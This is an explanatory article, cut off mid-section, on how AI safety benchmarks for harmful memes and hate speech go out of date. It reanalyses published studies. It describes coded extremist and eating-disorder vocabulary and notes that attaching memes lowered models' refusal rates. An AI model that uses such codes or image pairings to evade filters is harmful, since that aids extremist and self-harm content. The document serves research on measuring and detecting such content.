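# Keeping AI safety benchmarks current as harmful online content and memes change

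## What a safety benchmark represents and how its content ages

A safety benchmark is a set of test items with a scoring rule. Researchers and AI companies use these benchmarks to measure how often a model behaves unsafely or fails to recognise harm. For example, they show it hateful posts or ask it to write a scam email, then count the bad answers. People use the scores to compare models and track progress over time. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, one of whom also saw them as a way for outsiders to hold AI companies to account.

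Most benchmarks are static, so their items and labels do not change after publication, while what people post online changes quickly. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025), a study of hate speech tests, describes static benchmarks as "grounded to the specific timestamp in which they were developed". A score therefore describes a model's behaviour on content from a particular period. Someone who reads that score two years later mostly wants to know how the model handles current content. How well the old score indicates this depends on what went into the benchmark and what has happened online since.

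### What goes into a benchmark

MemeSafetyBench is a good example because it is large and its creators openly acknowledged that it would become dated. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* to test vision-language models, which take images as well as text. It contains 50,430 pairs, each combining a real meme with a written instruction. The instruction is harmful in 46,599 pairs (such as writing fake news or a toxic comment) and harmless in 3,831 (such as writing an uplifting story or suggesting a proverb). Without the harmless pairs, a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe. The memes come from nine public datasets that appeared between 2020 and 2024, so some were already several years old when the benchmark came out.

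Every item also has labels. Here they record whether the item is harmful and which of ten categories it belongs to, including fraud, self-harm, hate speech, false information and copyright violations. The July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini, a language model, sorted the memes into these categories, so the category labels reflect one model's reading at one date. The category list ages slowly because a category such as "False or misleading information" can include a hoax from any year. This is convenient for the maintainer but can be misleading, since a benchmark can have thousands of items across all ten categories and none posted this year.

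MemeSafetyBench's scoring rule turns answers into three rates, each a proportion of all answers. The harmful response rate is the share with harmful content, the refusal rate is the share in which the model declines, and the task completion rate is the share that do what the instruction asked. A small model may ramble in a harmful way without producing the forum post it was asked to write, and a single rate would not distinguish this from competent help.

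There are too many of these answers for people to score, so the benchmark uses judge models, which are AI models that score the answers of the model under test. WildGuard, a moderation model, judges harm and refusal, and GPT-4o mini judges completion. Lee and colleagues compared the completion verdicts with a human annotator's on 390 answers and found 93% agreement. With GPT-4.1 mini in the same role, agreement fell to 62%, mainly because it counted refusals as completed tasks. The judges are therefore part of the benchmark, just as the memes are, and they can also go out of date. Lee and colleagues list knowledge cutoffs among the weaknesses of the models they relied on. A judge may pass a harmful answer if the code words in it were missing from the judge's training data.

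MemeSafetyBench tests whether a model refuses to help produce harm. Other benchmarks test whether a model recognises harmful content, as a content moderator does. These include HateXplain and HateCheck, two of the hate speech tests that Di Bonaventura and colleagues examined. In both, the model classifies a sentence as hateful or not and scores a point if its answer matches the stored label. *MemeArena* (2025) is a more elaborate test, in which a panel of models votes on how well other models understand why a meme is harmful.

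Recognition tests and refusal tests age differently. In a recognition test, the label is the answer key, so an outdated label causes correct answers to be marked wrong. In a refusal test, the instruction often states the harm in plain words, and "write a scam email" will mean the same thing in ten years. Old memes might therefore do little damage to a refusal benchmark.

Evidence from MemeSafetyBench shows that a picture can change how a model answers a harmful instruction, so it matters which pictures a safety benchmark contains. Lee and colleagues gave five models 514 harmful instructions, once as text alone and once with a meme attached. Adding the meme lowered the average refusal rate from 54.55% to 26.30% and raised the rate of harmful answers from 31.61% to 58.95%. Synthetic pictures and images of written-out harmful text also made the models less safe, though on average less than memes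 did. In the main experiment, all fourteen models moved in the same direction. These were open models with at most 38 billion parameters, well behind current ones, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for newer models. The experiment compared a meme with no meme, so it doesn't show whether a new meme has more effect than an old one.

Lee and colleagues warned that their meme collection, like any static benchmark, may "become less representative of current trends and newly emerging harmful narratives", or of new meme formats, and called for continuous updates. They added that their memes probably lean towards English-speaking internet culture, a gap in coverage that existed at publication and is not a result of ageing.

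Benchmarks in this field often use old memes. *MemeArena*, released in October 2025, uses memes from three datasets dated 2020, 2021 and 2022. A few months later, *All Changes May Have Invariant Principles* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful memes as they evolve, reported that no usable benchmark existed for that purpose, so its researchers had to collect memes with known dates themselves.

### Four ways the content ages

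A safety benchmark can become outdated through distribution shift or concept shift. Distribution shift is a change in which kinds of content circulate, and how often. The benchmark's old items are still correct, but new ones are missing. Concept shift is a change in what the same content means or whether it counts as harmful. It leaves some old items with the wrong label, which adding new items does not fix.

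Even a health misinformation benchmark that covers many false claims can become outdated when a new claim spreads. In interviews with developers, Li and colleagues posed a hypothetical case in which the new claim was that taking acetaminophen (paracetamol) in pregnancy causes autism in the child. The benchmark's existing items would still be labeled correctly, but it would lack the claim that people were now asking chatbots about. This is the simplest form of distribution shift. One developer gave the real example of a recent wave of bad advice about the weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, which had changed the mix of harmful content online.

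If a narrative is missing from the benchmark, the results provide no evidence about whether the model would pass or fail on it. A model that deals sensibly with older false claims about drugs and pregnancy may well deal sensibly with the missing one.

**New code words.** The second scenario in the same interview guide concerns eating disorders. The benchmark has the explicit terms, but the communities have moved on to euphemisms such as "spicy water" for appetite suppressants. That phrase is only an illustration, which isn't enough evidence to add it to a blocklist, but documented cases are easy to find. Brouk's *Purdue Psychological Sciences undergraduate researcher examines how TikTok may amplify eating disorder content* describes a student project in which Veronica Chavez Hamilton examined 2,647 TikTok videos from 2024 and 2025. TikTok had banned the hashtags "pro-ana" and "pro-mia" (for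 anorexia and bulimia), but users got round the ban with hashtags such as #ednotedsheeran, in which "ed" means eating disorder, not Ed Sheeran. It appeared 383 times, making it the fourth most common hashtag in the collection. Hamilton gathered the videos by searching eating-disorder hashtags, so the count shows that people use the code but not how common it is on TikTok as a whole.

This turnover happens because users can replace a code word once outsiders recognise it, as Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Surface Forms*, a study of coded language in 2,000 recent posts from TikTok and Bluesky. They add that detectors with a fixed list of terms struggle with the replacements. Peter Benzoni came to much the same view in *Lexical laundering* (2026), published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism. Benzoni followed antisemitic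 slang from the forum 4chan into mainstream feeds, and describes a process that makes new terms, many of them harmless-looking to outsiders, faster than blocklists can catch them. A benchmark whose items consist of last year's slang is also a fixed list, and has the same weakness.

Whether a new term counts as distribution shift or concept shift depends on how people made it. A new coinage like #ednotedsheeran has no earlier meaning and expresses an old message in a new spelling, so its arrival is distribution shift. "Spicy water" consists of ordinary words, and many people who write it will mean sparkling water. Firoozfar and colleagues classify such cases as "conventional sign reassignment", in which an existing sign keeps its form but takes on a new meaning within a group. If a benchmark already contains the phrase in a harmless item, that item's label may now be doubtful, which is concept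 shift. If the benchmark doesn't contain the phrase, the maintainer only needs to add items that use it.

**Old words with new meanings.** When an existing word gains a new meaning, the change is entirely concept shift. "Gammon" is a cut of ham, and it became an insult in British politics. Di Bonaventura and colleagues use it to show how several changes can happen together: the word took on a new sense, moved into political talk, and turned negative. They also mention the reverse, in which a group reclaims a slur used against it. Such changes can be fast. In *Leveraging time-dependent lexical features for offensive language detection*, McGillivray, Alahapperuma and colleagues (2022) searched for words that had gained or lost an offensive meaning within a two-year window, 2019 to 2020.

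A benchmark might contain a post that calls a group of voters "gammon", which its annotators marked harmless because they knew the word only as a name for ham. A model with up-to-date English would flag the post and lose a point on its recognition score, while a model as out of date as the annotators would gain one. The maintainer can't fix this by relabelling every item that contains "gammon", because the word is still used for the meat, so someone has to read each post in context.

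The original labels were also open to dispute. Li and colleagues cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks, 94% of which disclosed uncertainty about their labels. When new annotators disagree with an old label, the item's meaning may have changed, or the new annotators may simply judge it differently than the original ones did.

**New meme formats.** A meme format is a reusable image, layout or phrase that people fill with new content. The best-documented recent case is "Agartha", named after a mythical kingdom inside the hollow Earth. *Neonazismus und Social Media* (Süshardt, 2026) traces the name from nineteenth-century French writing through neo-Nazi esotericism, and dates its success as a viral format to 2025. The videos are rarely exact copies of one another, but they share certain hashtags, remixes of pop songs, especially Men at Work's "Down Under", and imagery of a superior race underground.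 The Blue Square Alliance, which campaigns against antisemitism, describes how a reel joking about who would be "welcome in Agartha" became a template for others.

*Hollow‑Earth myths and Nazi UFOs on TikTok* (Risius and David, 2026) analysed a network of more than 43,000 Agartha-related videos. Many use AI-generated pictures, such as Hitler in Antarctica with a can of White Monster energy drink. Raw milk stands for white supremacy. The number 271, which occurs in hundreds of the videos, refers to the false claim that only 271,000 people died in the Holocaust. Swastikas also appear, often for a fraction of a second.

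The 2025 version of MemeSafetyBench can't contain any of this, because its newest source dataset dates from 2024. Its items are also still images, so they can't include a song or a symbol that flashes by. The format is a case of distribution shift, because a new kind of post now makes up a share of what circulates. The racism in it is old, and a model that knows the history of that racism may recognize some of it in the new format. But the format has also changed the meaning of things that existed before it, which is concept shift. Süshardt argues that "Down Under" now works as a coded signal on the far right even when nothing in the video refers to Agartha. A picture of a man with an energy drink, harmless in any dataset from 2022, may now be a reference to the meme, though usually it still isn't. In an interview with The Atlantic, quoted in ISD's *New viral meme draws from Nazi conspiracy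 theories* (2026), Cody Zoschak of ISD emphasized the meme's origin in "a racist, anti-Semitic community", which is information that a model given only the image doesn't have.

Agartha is one of several such cases. *Hate in Small Portions* (2026), by Wyn Brodersen and Maik Fielitz, was published by VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism. It opens with a video that a local politician from Germany's AfD shared in February 2026. The video asked whether "an Austrian painter" had been right that elites drink children's blood, with a juice-box emoji next to the word "elite". The accusation dates from the Middle Ages, but its presentation is new. *Antisemitism as Gym Humor*, by CyberWell, which monitors antisemitism online, tracks another format, fitness videos made with AI tools that mock Jews. CyberWell says that platforms hesitated to act on an early version, "Promised 3,000 Years Ago",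 because it was presented as humour. Someone labelling memes for a benchmark in those first weeks might have hesitated too, and a hesitant first label can stay in a static benchmark permanently.

Real posts mix these changes, and they are hard to separate. Di Bonaventura and colleagues measured how shifts in meaning, topic and tone together affected models, and did not try to separate them in their own data. For a maintainer, a rough sorting is usually enough if it shows whether to add items or correct them.

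### Contamination and saturation are different problems

Even if harmful content does not change, a benchmark can become less useful through contamination, which is the presence of its items in a model's training data. The model may then give the safe answer because it has seen that item before, which makes the score a poor measure of its behaviour on similar items it has not seen. Publishing a benchmark exposes it to this risk. One industry developer told Li and colleagues that a prompt is only valid until you share it with someone, and gave each published dataset an estimated expiry date. When a benchmark reuses public memes, its images are exposed from the start, because they were available for download years before anyone wrote the test.

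A benchmark is saturated when most models score near the maximum. If ten models all score between 98% and 99%, the benchmark no longer separates them, even if its items are current and well labelled. MemeSafetyBench was far from saturated in 2025. With memes attached, the fourteen models gave harmful answers to between 8.80% and 75.41% of the harmful instructions.

People confuse contamination and saturation with ageing because all three often produce a high score that people trust too much. Fixing contamination only requires unseen items, which may use the same old formats and slang, while fixing saturation requires harder items. Neither repair adds narratives that have appeared recently. Adding this year's memes extends a benchmark's coverage, but every model may still score 99% on it.

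Memorisation can also make it hard to measure the effect of new content. A model that has memorised the old items will score well on them and perhaps badly on new formats. The drop then looks like the effect of new content, when part of it occurs because the model can no longer rely on memorised answers. Separating the two effects requires unseen items in the old formats as well as items in the new ones. If the score already falls on unseen items in the old formats, that part of the drop is not due to new content.

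### What a gap in coverage does to the score

The effect of missing content on a score is a matter of simple arithmetic. Coverage is the share of currently circulating harmful content that has a counterpart in the benchmark. Call the uncovered share *u*, so that coverage is 1 − *u*. The score that the model would get on everything in circulation is a weighted average:

true score = (1 − *u*) × score on covered content + *u* × score on uncovered content

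In a hypothetical example, a model responds safely to 95% of items in old formats and 70% of items in new ones, and new formats make up 40% of what circulates. The model's true score is then 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%, but its published score is still 95% because the benchmark contains only old formats.

With a ten-point gap, the model's real failure rate is 15%, three times the published 5%.

Subtracting the true score from the published one gives the size of the error:

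overstatement = *u* × (score on covered content − score on uncovered content)

An old score is substantially wrong only if new formats make up a large share of circulation and the model performs very differently on them than on old ones. If the model scores 94% on new formats, almost as well as on old ones, the error with *u* = 0.4 is less than half a point. If it scores only 70% on them but they make up just 2% of circulation, the error is half a point. If the model does better on new content than on old, the published score is too low. A benchmark from 2021 could therefore still give an accurate score in principle.

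The formula doesn't specify what counts as a counterpart. A new Agartha video might be covered if the benchmark has any other Agartha video, or only if it has one with the same code number. The formula also doesn't specify whether to count posts or views, which matters because a single viral template can be a small share of the posts but a large share of the views. For a refusal benchmark, the relevant population is the requests that people send to models, which outsiders can rarely see.

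A benchmark that covers every format in circulation can still give an incorrect score if the mix of formats changes. If a model scores 99% on one format and 91% on another, and each makes up half the benchmark, its benchmark score is 95%. But if the harder format now makes up 80% of circulation, the true score is 0.2 × 99 + 0.8 × 91 = 92.6%. Reweighting the existing items to match the current mix corrects the score.

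Concept shift needs a separate correction because the formula assumes that the score on covered content is accurate, and outdated labels make it inaccurate. Suppose that 5% of the items in a recognition test now have the wrong label, and that the model agrees with the old labels 95% of the time throughout the test. The model is then right on only 5% of the mislabeled items, and its corrected score on covered content is 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 5 = 90.5%. Using this figure instead of 95% in the example above lowers the true score from 85% to 82.3%. The same correction would raise the score of a model that had kept up with the language.

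In practice, the score on uncovered content is the hardest number to get because the benchmark has no items for it, but the formula still limits what the true score can be. With *u* = 0.4 and a score of 95% on covered content, the covered part contributes 57 points and the uncovered part contributes 0 to 40, so the true score is between 57% and 97%. With *u* = 0.1, the range is 85.5% to 95.5%. Someone who knows that a benchmark is old but has no estimate of *u* can't tell which of these ranges applies.

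## How far ageing distorts scores

Several studies have compared scores on older and newer content, and some found drops of more than 20 points. Most of them tested old detectors on new posts, but benchmark maintainers need to know how well old posts test a new model. Di Bonaventura and colleagues studied this directly in *Hatevolution*, but their published numbers don't support their main conclusions.

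### Old detectors and old benchmarks

A detector trained on posts from 2017 may do badly on posts from 2026, and its low score then correctly reflects its outdated training data. But if the benchmark's own test items are from 2017, a new model may get a high score that overstates how well it would do on posts from 2026.

Most of these studies measure performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful posts that the detector flags).

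F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a detector flags 50 posts as hateful, is right about 40 of them, and misses another 40 hateful posts. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5, and its F1 is 0.62. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.01 a point. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for hateful posts and the F1 for harmless posts.

The evidence that detectors age is old and fairly consistent. *HALTT* (2026), which presents a dictionary of hateful terms covering more than a century, summarises this evidence as showing that performance drops sharply on data far in time from the training data. In 2020, Florio and colleagues trained two classifiers on Italian tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested them on tweets from September 2018 to February 2019. Over those six months, one classifier's F1 fell by 23 points and the other's by 28.

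*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) used reader comments submitted to a German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020, each accepted or rejected by the newspaper's moderators. The researchers trained one classifier on the first year only and another on an equally large sample from the whole period. On comments from the last eight months, the first classifier scored 0.590 and the second 0.632.

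The monthly figures are more informative than these averages. The classifier trained only on old data fell from 0.655 in November 2019 to 0.473 in June 2020, a loss of 18 points. The other classifier, which got a third of its training data from the test period, still lost 12 points, falling from 0.693 to 0.572. This may be because the later comments were harder to judge, though its training data was also partly out of date. The gap between the two classifiers is a better measure of ageing than either one's decline. It grew from 4 points to 10, with a peak of 12 in March 2020, when the vocabulary of the pandemic arrived.

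Justen and colleagues also split their data into five four-month blocks, trained a classifier on each block, and tested it on the others. Classifiers lost up to 31 points on later blocks but little or nothing on earlier ones. The second result is the one that matters for benchmarks, because a new model run on an old benchmark is also being tested on older content. A good score on older comments did not show how badly the same classifier would do on later ones.

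The size of these losses doesn't carry over to current models. Justen and colleagues' classifiers counted the 3,000 most frequent words and word pairs, so they could not use a word missing from the training data. A large language model is trained on far more text and can often infer the meaning of an unfamiliar word from the sentence around it.

### Twenty models on six years of Reddit comments

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o. They asked each model to classify Reddit comments from 2017 to 2022 as "respectful" or "toxic", and calculated F1 for every year. GPT-4o had the best average, but its F1 on hateful comments fell every year, from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. Most of the other models also scored lower on hateful comments in 2022 than in 2017, and higher on harmless ones.

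They attribute this to models relying on older word associations, which have more evidence in the training data, and missing newer ones. If they are right, this is concept shift, and a benchmark from 2017 overstates how well every model on the list performs.

The comments are an odd place to look for this effect, because about 81% of the 15,000 are in Indonesian. They come from a dataset that Haber, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data*, starting from Reddit users in Singapore. The researchers filtered out most English comments, and the only English version of the dataset they describe came from Google Translate. If Di Bonaventura and colleagues used that version, their models processed machine translations, which are likely to lose slang first. Haber and colleagues' own English detector caught only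 50% of attacks in the translated comments, while the best Indonesian detector caught 68% in the originals.

Most of the "hateful" comments in *Hatevolution* also aren't hate speech in the usual sense. Haber and colleagues labelled "online attacks", which include any insult aimed at an identifiable person. Only 9% of the attacks target a social group, and 71% target an individual. The comments were hard to label, and all three annotators agreed on only 49% of them.

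The training data for GPT-4o, the strongest model, runs to October 2023, more than a year after the last comment in the test. The drop in its score between 2017 and 2022 therefore can't be due to the later comments coming after its training.

### Rarer attacks lower F1

A simpler explanation for much of the fall is that the later years contain fewer hateful comments. F1 on hateful comments depends on how common they are, even if the detector doesn't change. When hateful comments are rare, there are more harmless ones to flag by mistake, so precision drops.

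*Hatevolution* doesn't give the share of hateful comments for each year, but its F1 scores reveal it. One of the 20 models, FLAN-T5-small, has an F1 of zero on hateful comments in all six years, which is what happens if a model calls everything harmless. Such a model has a recall of 1 on harmless comments, and its precision is simply the share of comments that are harmless. Call that share *q*:

F1 on harmless comments = 2*q* / (1 + *q*), so *q* = F1 / (2 − F1)

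FLAN-T5-small's F1 on harmless comments rises from 0.671 in 2017 to 0.828 in 2022. These scores imply that about 50% of comments were hateful in 2017, 38% in 2018 and 33% in 2019. The share then fell more slowly, to 29% in 2022.

This inference rests on one weak model, so it needs checking. Two other models also have an F1 of zero on hateful comments in one year each, and the shares inferred from them almost match the first model's, at 51% for 2017 (mT0-base) and 30% for 2022 (mT0-small). Haber and colleagues' counts are consistent with this decline. In their full dataset, attacks fall from 51.9% of comments in 2017 to 38.7% in 2022. Their test set has 3,000 comments, the same number as *Hatevolution*, and 945 of them (about 32%) are attacks. The inferred yearly shares also average 32% when weighted by the number of comments from each year in the full dataset.

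An imaginary detector that always catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 30% of harmless comments would score lower on comments from 2022 than on those from 2017, because a smaller share of them are attacks. Out of 1,000 comments from 2017, 495 are attacks, so it catches 396 and wrongly flags about 152 others. Out of 1,000 from 2022, 294 are attacks, so it catches 235 and wrongly flags 212. Its F1 falls from 0.76 to 0.63. GPT-4o's fell from 0.76 to 0.60, so the changing mix of comments could account for about four fifths of the drop.

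The same arithmetic gives an estimate of what each model actually did. A model's two F1 scores for a year, together with the hateful share, determine how many attacks it caught and how many harmless comments it flagged. These are the results for five of the models, none of which appear in the paper:

| Model | F1 on hateful comments, 2017 → 2022 | Attacks caught | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
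| GPT-4o | 0.76 → 0.60 | 81% → 81% | 31% → 36% |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 0.75 → 0.56 | 74% → 66% | 23% → 30% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.68 → 0.53 | 87% → 93% | 66% → 67% |
| mT0-large | 0.50 → 0.38 | 49% → 49% | 44% → 44% |
| Perspective API | 0.49 → 0.44 | 35% → 34% | 8% → 8% |

Di Bonaventura and colleagues used mT0-large as their example of a model that declined over time. By this estimate, it behaved identically in both years, and its entire 12-point fall comes from a change in the mix of comments. GPT-4o caught the same share of attacks in 2022 as in 2017, which suggests it was not missing newer forms of abuse.

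FLAN-T5-xl, by contrast, caught fewer attacks and raised more false alarms. The changing mix explains only about half of its drop, so some models may really have done worse on later comments. But the 2017 figures come from a small sample. If the test set has the same mix of years as the full dataset, it includes about 140 comments from 2017, roughly 70 of them attacks. A rate measured on 70 comments has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and both GPT-4o's extra false alarms and FLAN-T5-xl's losses fall within that margin.

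The F1 scores are still valid, because a moderation team that faces fewer attacks will find that a larger share of its flags are mistakes. This is a different problem from models failing to understand new language, and adding new slang to the benchmark wouldn't fix it. The share of attacks caught and the share of harmless posts flagged are better measures for comparing years, since neither depends on how common attacks are.

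### Newly coined words

In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues looked at new vocabulary directly. They took 341 pairs of sentences from NeoBench, a collection of words that emerged between 2020 and 2023. Each pair is one sentence written twice, once with a new word, such as "doomscrolling", and once with an ordinary word that is supposed to keep the meaning the same. Three of the researchers labelled each sentence as hateful or not. A model that understands the new word should give both sentences the same label.

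Six of the 20 models changed their label on more than 10% of pairs, with FLAN-T5-large the worst at 16%. GPT-4o changed its label on 9.4%. Google's Perspective API, a tool for scoring toxic comments, changed its label on only 2.9% and was also the most accurate. A few models never changed their label, but mostly because they gave the same answer to everything.

This design avoids the problem of the yearly test because the mix of hateful and harmless sentences is the same on both sides. But models sometimes change their answer even when one familiar word is swapped for another, and the experiment has no pairs of that kind as a control. It therefore can't show how much of the 9.4% is due to the word being new.

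Two details suggest that newness wasn't the main cause. The rate of changed labels didn't rise with the year the word appeared. For GPT-4o, it was 10.4% for words from 2020, 7.8% for 2021 and 9.0% for 2022. Old words with new meanings, which ought to be the most confusing, also caused slightly fewer changes on average (5.3%) than newly built words like "doomscrolling" (6.5%).

The sentences are also mostly harmless. The results of a model that labels everything harmless imply that only about 20 of the 341 sentences (6%) are hateful. A model that changes its label on 14% of pairs must therefore do so mainly on harmless sentences. This means the experiment measures erratic labelling of harmless text more than it measures hate speech that models miss because it uses new words.

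### Do static benchmarks still rank models correctly?

Even if old scores are too high, a benchmark can still help people choose between models, as long as the best model on old content is also the best on new content. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested this by ranking their 20 models on four static benchmarks and comparing each ranking with the one from the yearly Reddit test. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is +1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

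All four correlations with the yearly test were negative, between −0.15 and −0.28. The researchers conclude that static benchmarks are "an unreliable predictor over time". Correlations for the sentence pairs ranged from −0.31 to +0.19.

With only 20 models, these correlations are very uncertain. Di Bonaventura and colleagues give a 90% confidence interval for each of the eight, and every interval includes zero. The interval for HateCheck and the yearly test runs from −0.59 to +0.13. The static rankings might therefore be unrelated to the yearly one, somewhat opposed to it, or weakly in agreement with it.

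There is a bigger problem, which is that the published correlations don't match the published scores. The paper lists every model's score on every test, so anyone can rank the models and repeat the calculation. The results are strongly positive:

| Static benchmark | Published correlation with the yearly test | Published 90% interval | Recalculated from the published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 | −0.59 to 0.13 | +0.70 |
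| Dynabench | −0.15 | −0.50 to 0.24 | +0.70 |
| HateXplain | −0.25 | −0.58 to 0.14 | +0.75 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | −0.28 | −0.60 to 0.11 | +0.66 |

The paper's formula gives an interval of 0.44 to 0.85 around +0.70, well above zero. For the sentence pairs, ranking the models by macro F1 gives correlations between +0.57 and +0.68.

An error in the original calculation seems the most likely reason that the reported correlations don't match the published scores. The researchers may have ranked the models on the yearly test by something other than the average they printed, but that wouldn't explain why the correlations between the static benchmarks are also wrong. They report 0.39 between HateCheck and Dynabench, while the published scores give 0.93. The code is public, so someone could settle the matter by running it. Until then, nobody should cite the negative correlations as evidence that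 static benchmarks are misleading.

The static benchmarks' rankings match the 2022 results at least as well as the 2017 results, which is not what we would expect if the benchmarks lost their value with time. HateCheck's ranking has a correlation of 0.68 with the models' macro F1 on 2017 comments and 0.73 on 2022 comments. For HateXplain, the correlations are 0.69 and 0.79. This is a weak test of ageing, because all four static benchmarks date from 2021 and only the 2022 comments are newer.

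Much of the high correlation across the 20 models comes from the lowest scorers, because small models that fail one test fail them all. Among the ten models that score best on HateCheck, the correlation with the yearly test is −0.22, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample that small. In this comparison, static benchmarks separated strong models from weak ones but did not help in choosing among the strong ones.

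The clearest example is a series of four detectors, RoBERTa-dyna-r1 to r4, each trained on one more round of posts that people had written to fool the previous version. Between the first and the last, the score on HateCheck rose from 0.62 to 0.95, while the score on the yearly test of Reddit comments went from 0.598 to 0.592. A developer using only HateCheck would have missed this lack of progress on Reddit comments. But ageing probably doesn't explain the difference. The training posts and HateCheck's sentences were both written to test detectors, and getting better at spotting them didn't help with ordinary comments.

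### Persian tweets and the opposite trend

Models sometimes score higher on newer posts than on older ones. For *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) collected 10,000 Persian tweets, 1,000 from each year from 2013 to 2022, and had three native speakers label each one. GPT-5, with no special training for the task, had a macro F1 of 0.60 on tweets from 2013, 0.51 on those from 2015 and 0.91 on those from 2022.

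A detector trained on tweets from 2020 to early 2023 showed a similar pattern, scoring 0.58 on tweets from 2013 and 0.88 on tweets from 2022. Bokaei and colleagues suggest that models trained on recent language struggle with older language, and note that the early tweets have a more varied vocabulary. Their own results limit this explanation. A detector trained on tweets from all ten years still scored only 0.64 on 2013 and 0.90 on 2022, a gap of 0.26 compared with 0.30 for the detector trained on recent tweets.

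Hateful tweets also become more common over the decade. The paper's yearly percentages make sense only as each year's share of all the hateful tweets. Read that way, they imply that about 18% of the 2013 sample is hateful, rising to about 48% in the peak year. A rise of that size would add about 9 points to the macro F1 of the unchanging detector from the Reddit example. GPT-5 gained 31 points, so something else made the early years harder. Chance may be part of the reason, because each year's test has 200 tweets, and only about 37 of those from 2013 would be hateful.

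A benchmark of the 2013 tweets would therefore have made GPT-5 look much worse at handling 2022 tweets than it was. A benchmark of the 2017 Reddit comments would have made GPT-4o look better at handling 2022 comments than it was. No standard correction, such as subtracting a few points for each year of age, would work for both.

### Memes from 2025

There is much less evidence on images. The main source is *All Changes May Have Invariant Principles*, which collected 500 memes from Twitter for each quarter of 2025. Three specialists labelled the memes and agreed closely. The paper set aside 100 memes from each quarter as a test and used the other 400 to build detectors. It then compared a detector built from the test quarter's memes with one built from the previous quarter's.

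They tested two detectors in this way. RA-HMD, an existing detector, learns from labelled examples. RepMD, the researchers' own method, guides a general vision-language model. It starts from memes that such models misjudged and records how someone might have designed each one, for example by attributing a general fact to one ethnic group to suggest a stereotype. When a new meme arrives, RepMD looks up similar design steps and adds them to the prompt. This relies on the idea that the ways of making a harmful meme change more slowly than the pictures.

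RA-HMD lost 14, 13 and 11 F1 points in the three quarters tested when the researchers built it from the previous quarter's memes. RepMD with GPT-4o gained 7 points in the first of those quarters and lost about 1 in each of the other two. RepMD with Doubao-1.5-Vision-Pro, a ByteDance model, lost no points in any of the three.

Taken at face value, a detector can lose more than 10 points in three months, and a better method can avoid nearly all of the loss. There are several reasons not to take it at face value:

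- With 100 test memes, an accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. RepMD's small gains and losses are all within it. RA-HMD's drop is sturdier, because it recurs in all three quarters.
- RA-HMD was hardly working to begin with. Its accuracy was between 45% and 55% when built from the same quarter, where guessing would get about 50%. Built from the previous quarter, it fell as low as 31%, and reversing all its answers would have raised that to 69%. A detector in that state isn't a good measure of how fast memes change.
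- The Doubao results are the same in both conditions, to the decimal, for F1 and accuracy in all three quarters. Either it made no difference which quarter the guidance came from, or someone entered the same figures twice.

Missing a whole category of harmful meme lowered RA-HMD's score more than being three months out of date. The score fell 18 points in another experiment, when the researchers built RA-HMD from some categories and tested it on a different one, such as misogyny.

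These losses are all in detectors, so they are weak evidence of how ageing affects a benchmark. The results for models without added guidance are more useful, because the model stays the same and only the memes change. GPT-4o's F1 was 0.51 on memes from the second quarter, 0.56 on those from the third and 0.67 on those from the fourth. Doubao's was 0.67, 0.66 and 0.67. A benchmark made from the second quarter's memes would have underestimated GPT-4o's F1 on the fourth quarter's by 16 points, slightly more than chance would explain, but its estimate for Doubao would have been accurate.

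The researchers also examined the memes that RepMD got wrong. About 60% had very simple visual features that the models failed to interpret, such as the plain blocks that stand for people in Minecraft memes, and 35% involved a model ignoring the guidance and guessing. Only 5% were newly designed memes with a concept that RepMD had never seen. These figures describe one method's failures rather than what circulates online, so they don't estimate coverage, but they suggest that most of these errors would have happened even if memes hadn't changed.

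## Detecting that a benchmark has fallen behind

A high score can mean that a model is safe or that the benchmark lacks the content it would fail on, so the score alone can't show whether the benchmark is out of date. A maintainer can check in six practical ways, from comparing dates, which takes an afternoon, to building a second labelled test set and ranking models on both. It makes sense to start with the quickest ones and stop once the answer is clear.

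There is no agreed threshold for updating a benchmark. A workable rule is to update it once its score could be wrong by enough to change a decision, such as whether to release a model or which of two models to buy.

### Comparing dates

The maintainer records when each item first appeared online, then calculates for each harm category the newest date, the median date and the share of items from the past year. A single recent batch can make a benchmark look current even when most of its items are five years old. The dates of the posts matter more than the date of the dataset, since a meme in a 2024 dataset may have circulated since 2015. The maintainer also records the judge model's training cutoff.

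The date of a benchmark's newest item shows what the benchmark can't contain, but not whether the missing content affects the score. A benchmark whose newest item is from mid-2024, for example, can't contain the Agartha videos of 2025. GPT-4o scored lower on newer Reddit comments, but GPT-5 scored higher on newer Persian tweets, so no particular age makes a benchmark invalid.

An old date is therefore a reason to run the next check, but not enough reason to rebuild any part of the benchmark. Checking once a year is a sensible routine. A maintainer should also run the next check whenever a monitoring group documents a harmful format newer than the benchmark's newest item.

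### Matching a fresh sample against the benchmark

To estimate coverage, the maintainer must first define what counts as a match between a post and a benchmark item. A match might require the same target, accusation and meme format. The maintainer then collects recent harmful posts and counts those with no match in the benchmark. Similarity search can find the few items nearest to each post, so that nobody has to read the whole benchmark, and two people can then decide independently whether any of them match.

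Suppose that 30 of 200 fresh posts have no counterpart. The uncovered share is 15%, and the 95% interval around it, calculated with Wilson's method for proportions, runs from about 11% to 21%. Suppose also that the model responds safely to 90% of covered content. The covered part then contributes 0.85 × 90 = 76.5 points to the true rate, and the uncovered part contributes between 0 and 15. The true rate lies between 76.5% and 91.5%, whatever the model does on the new posts. The range changes with the estimate of the uncovered share:

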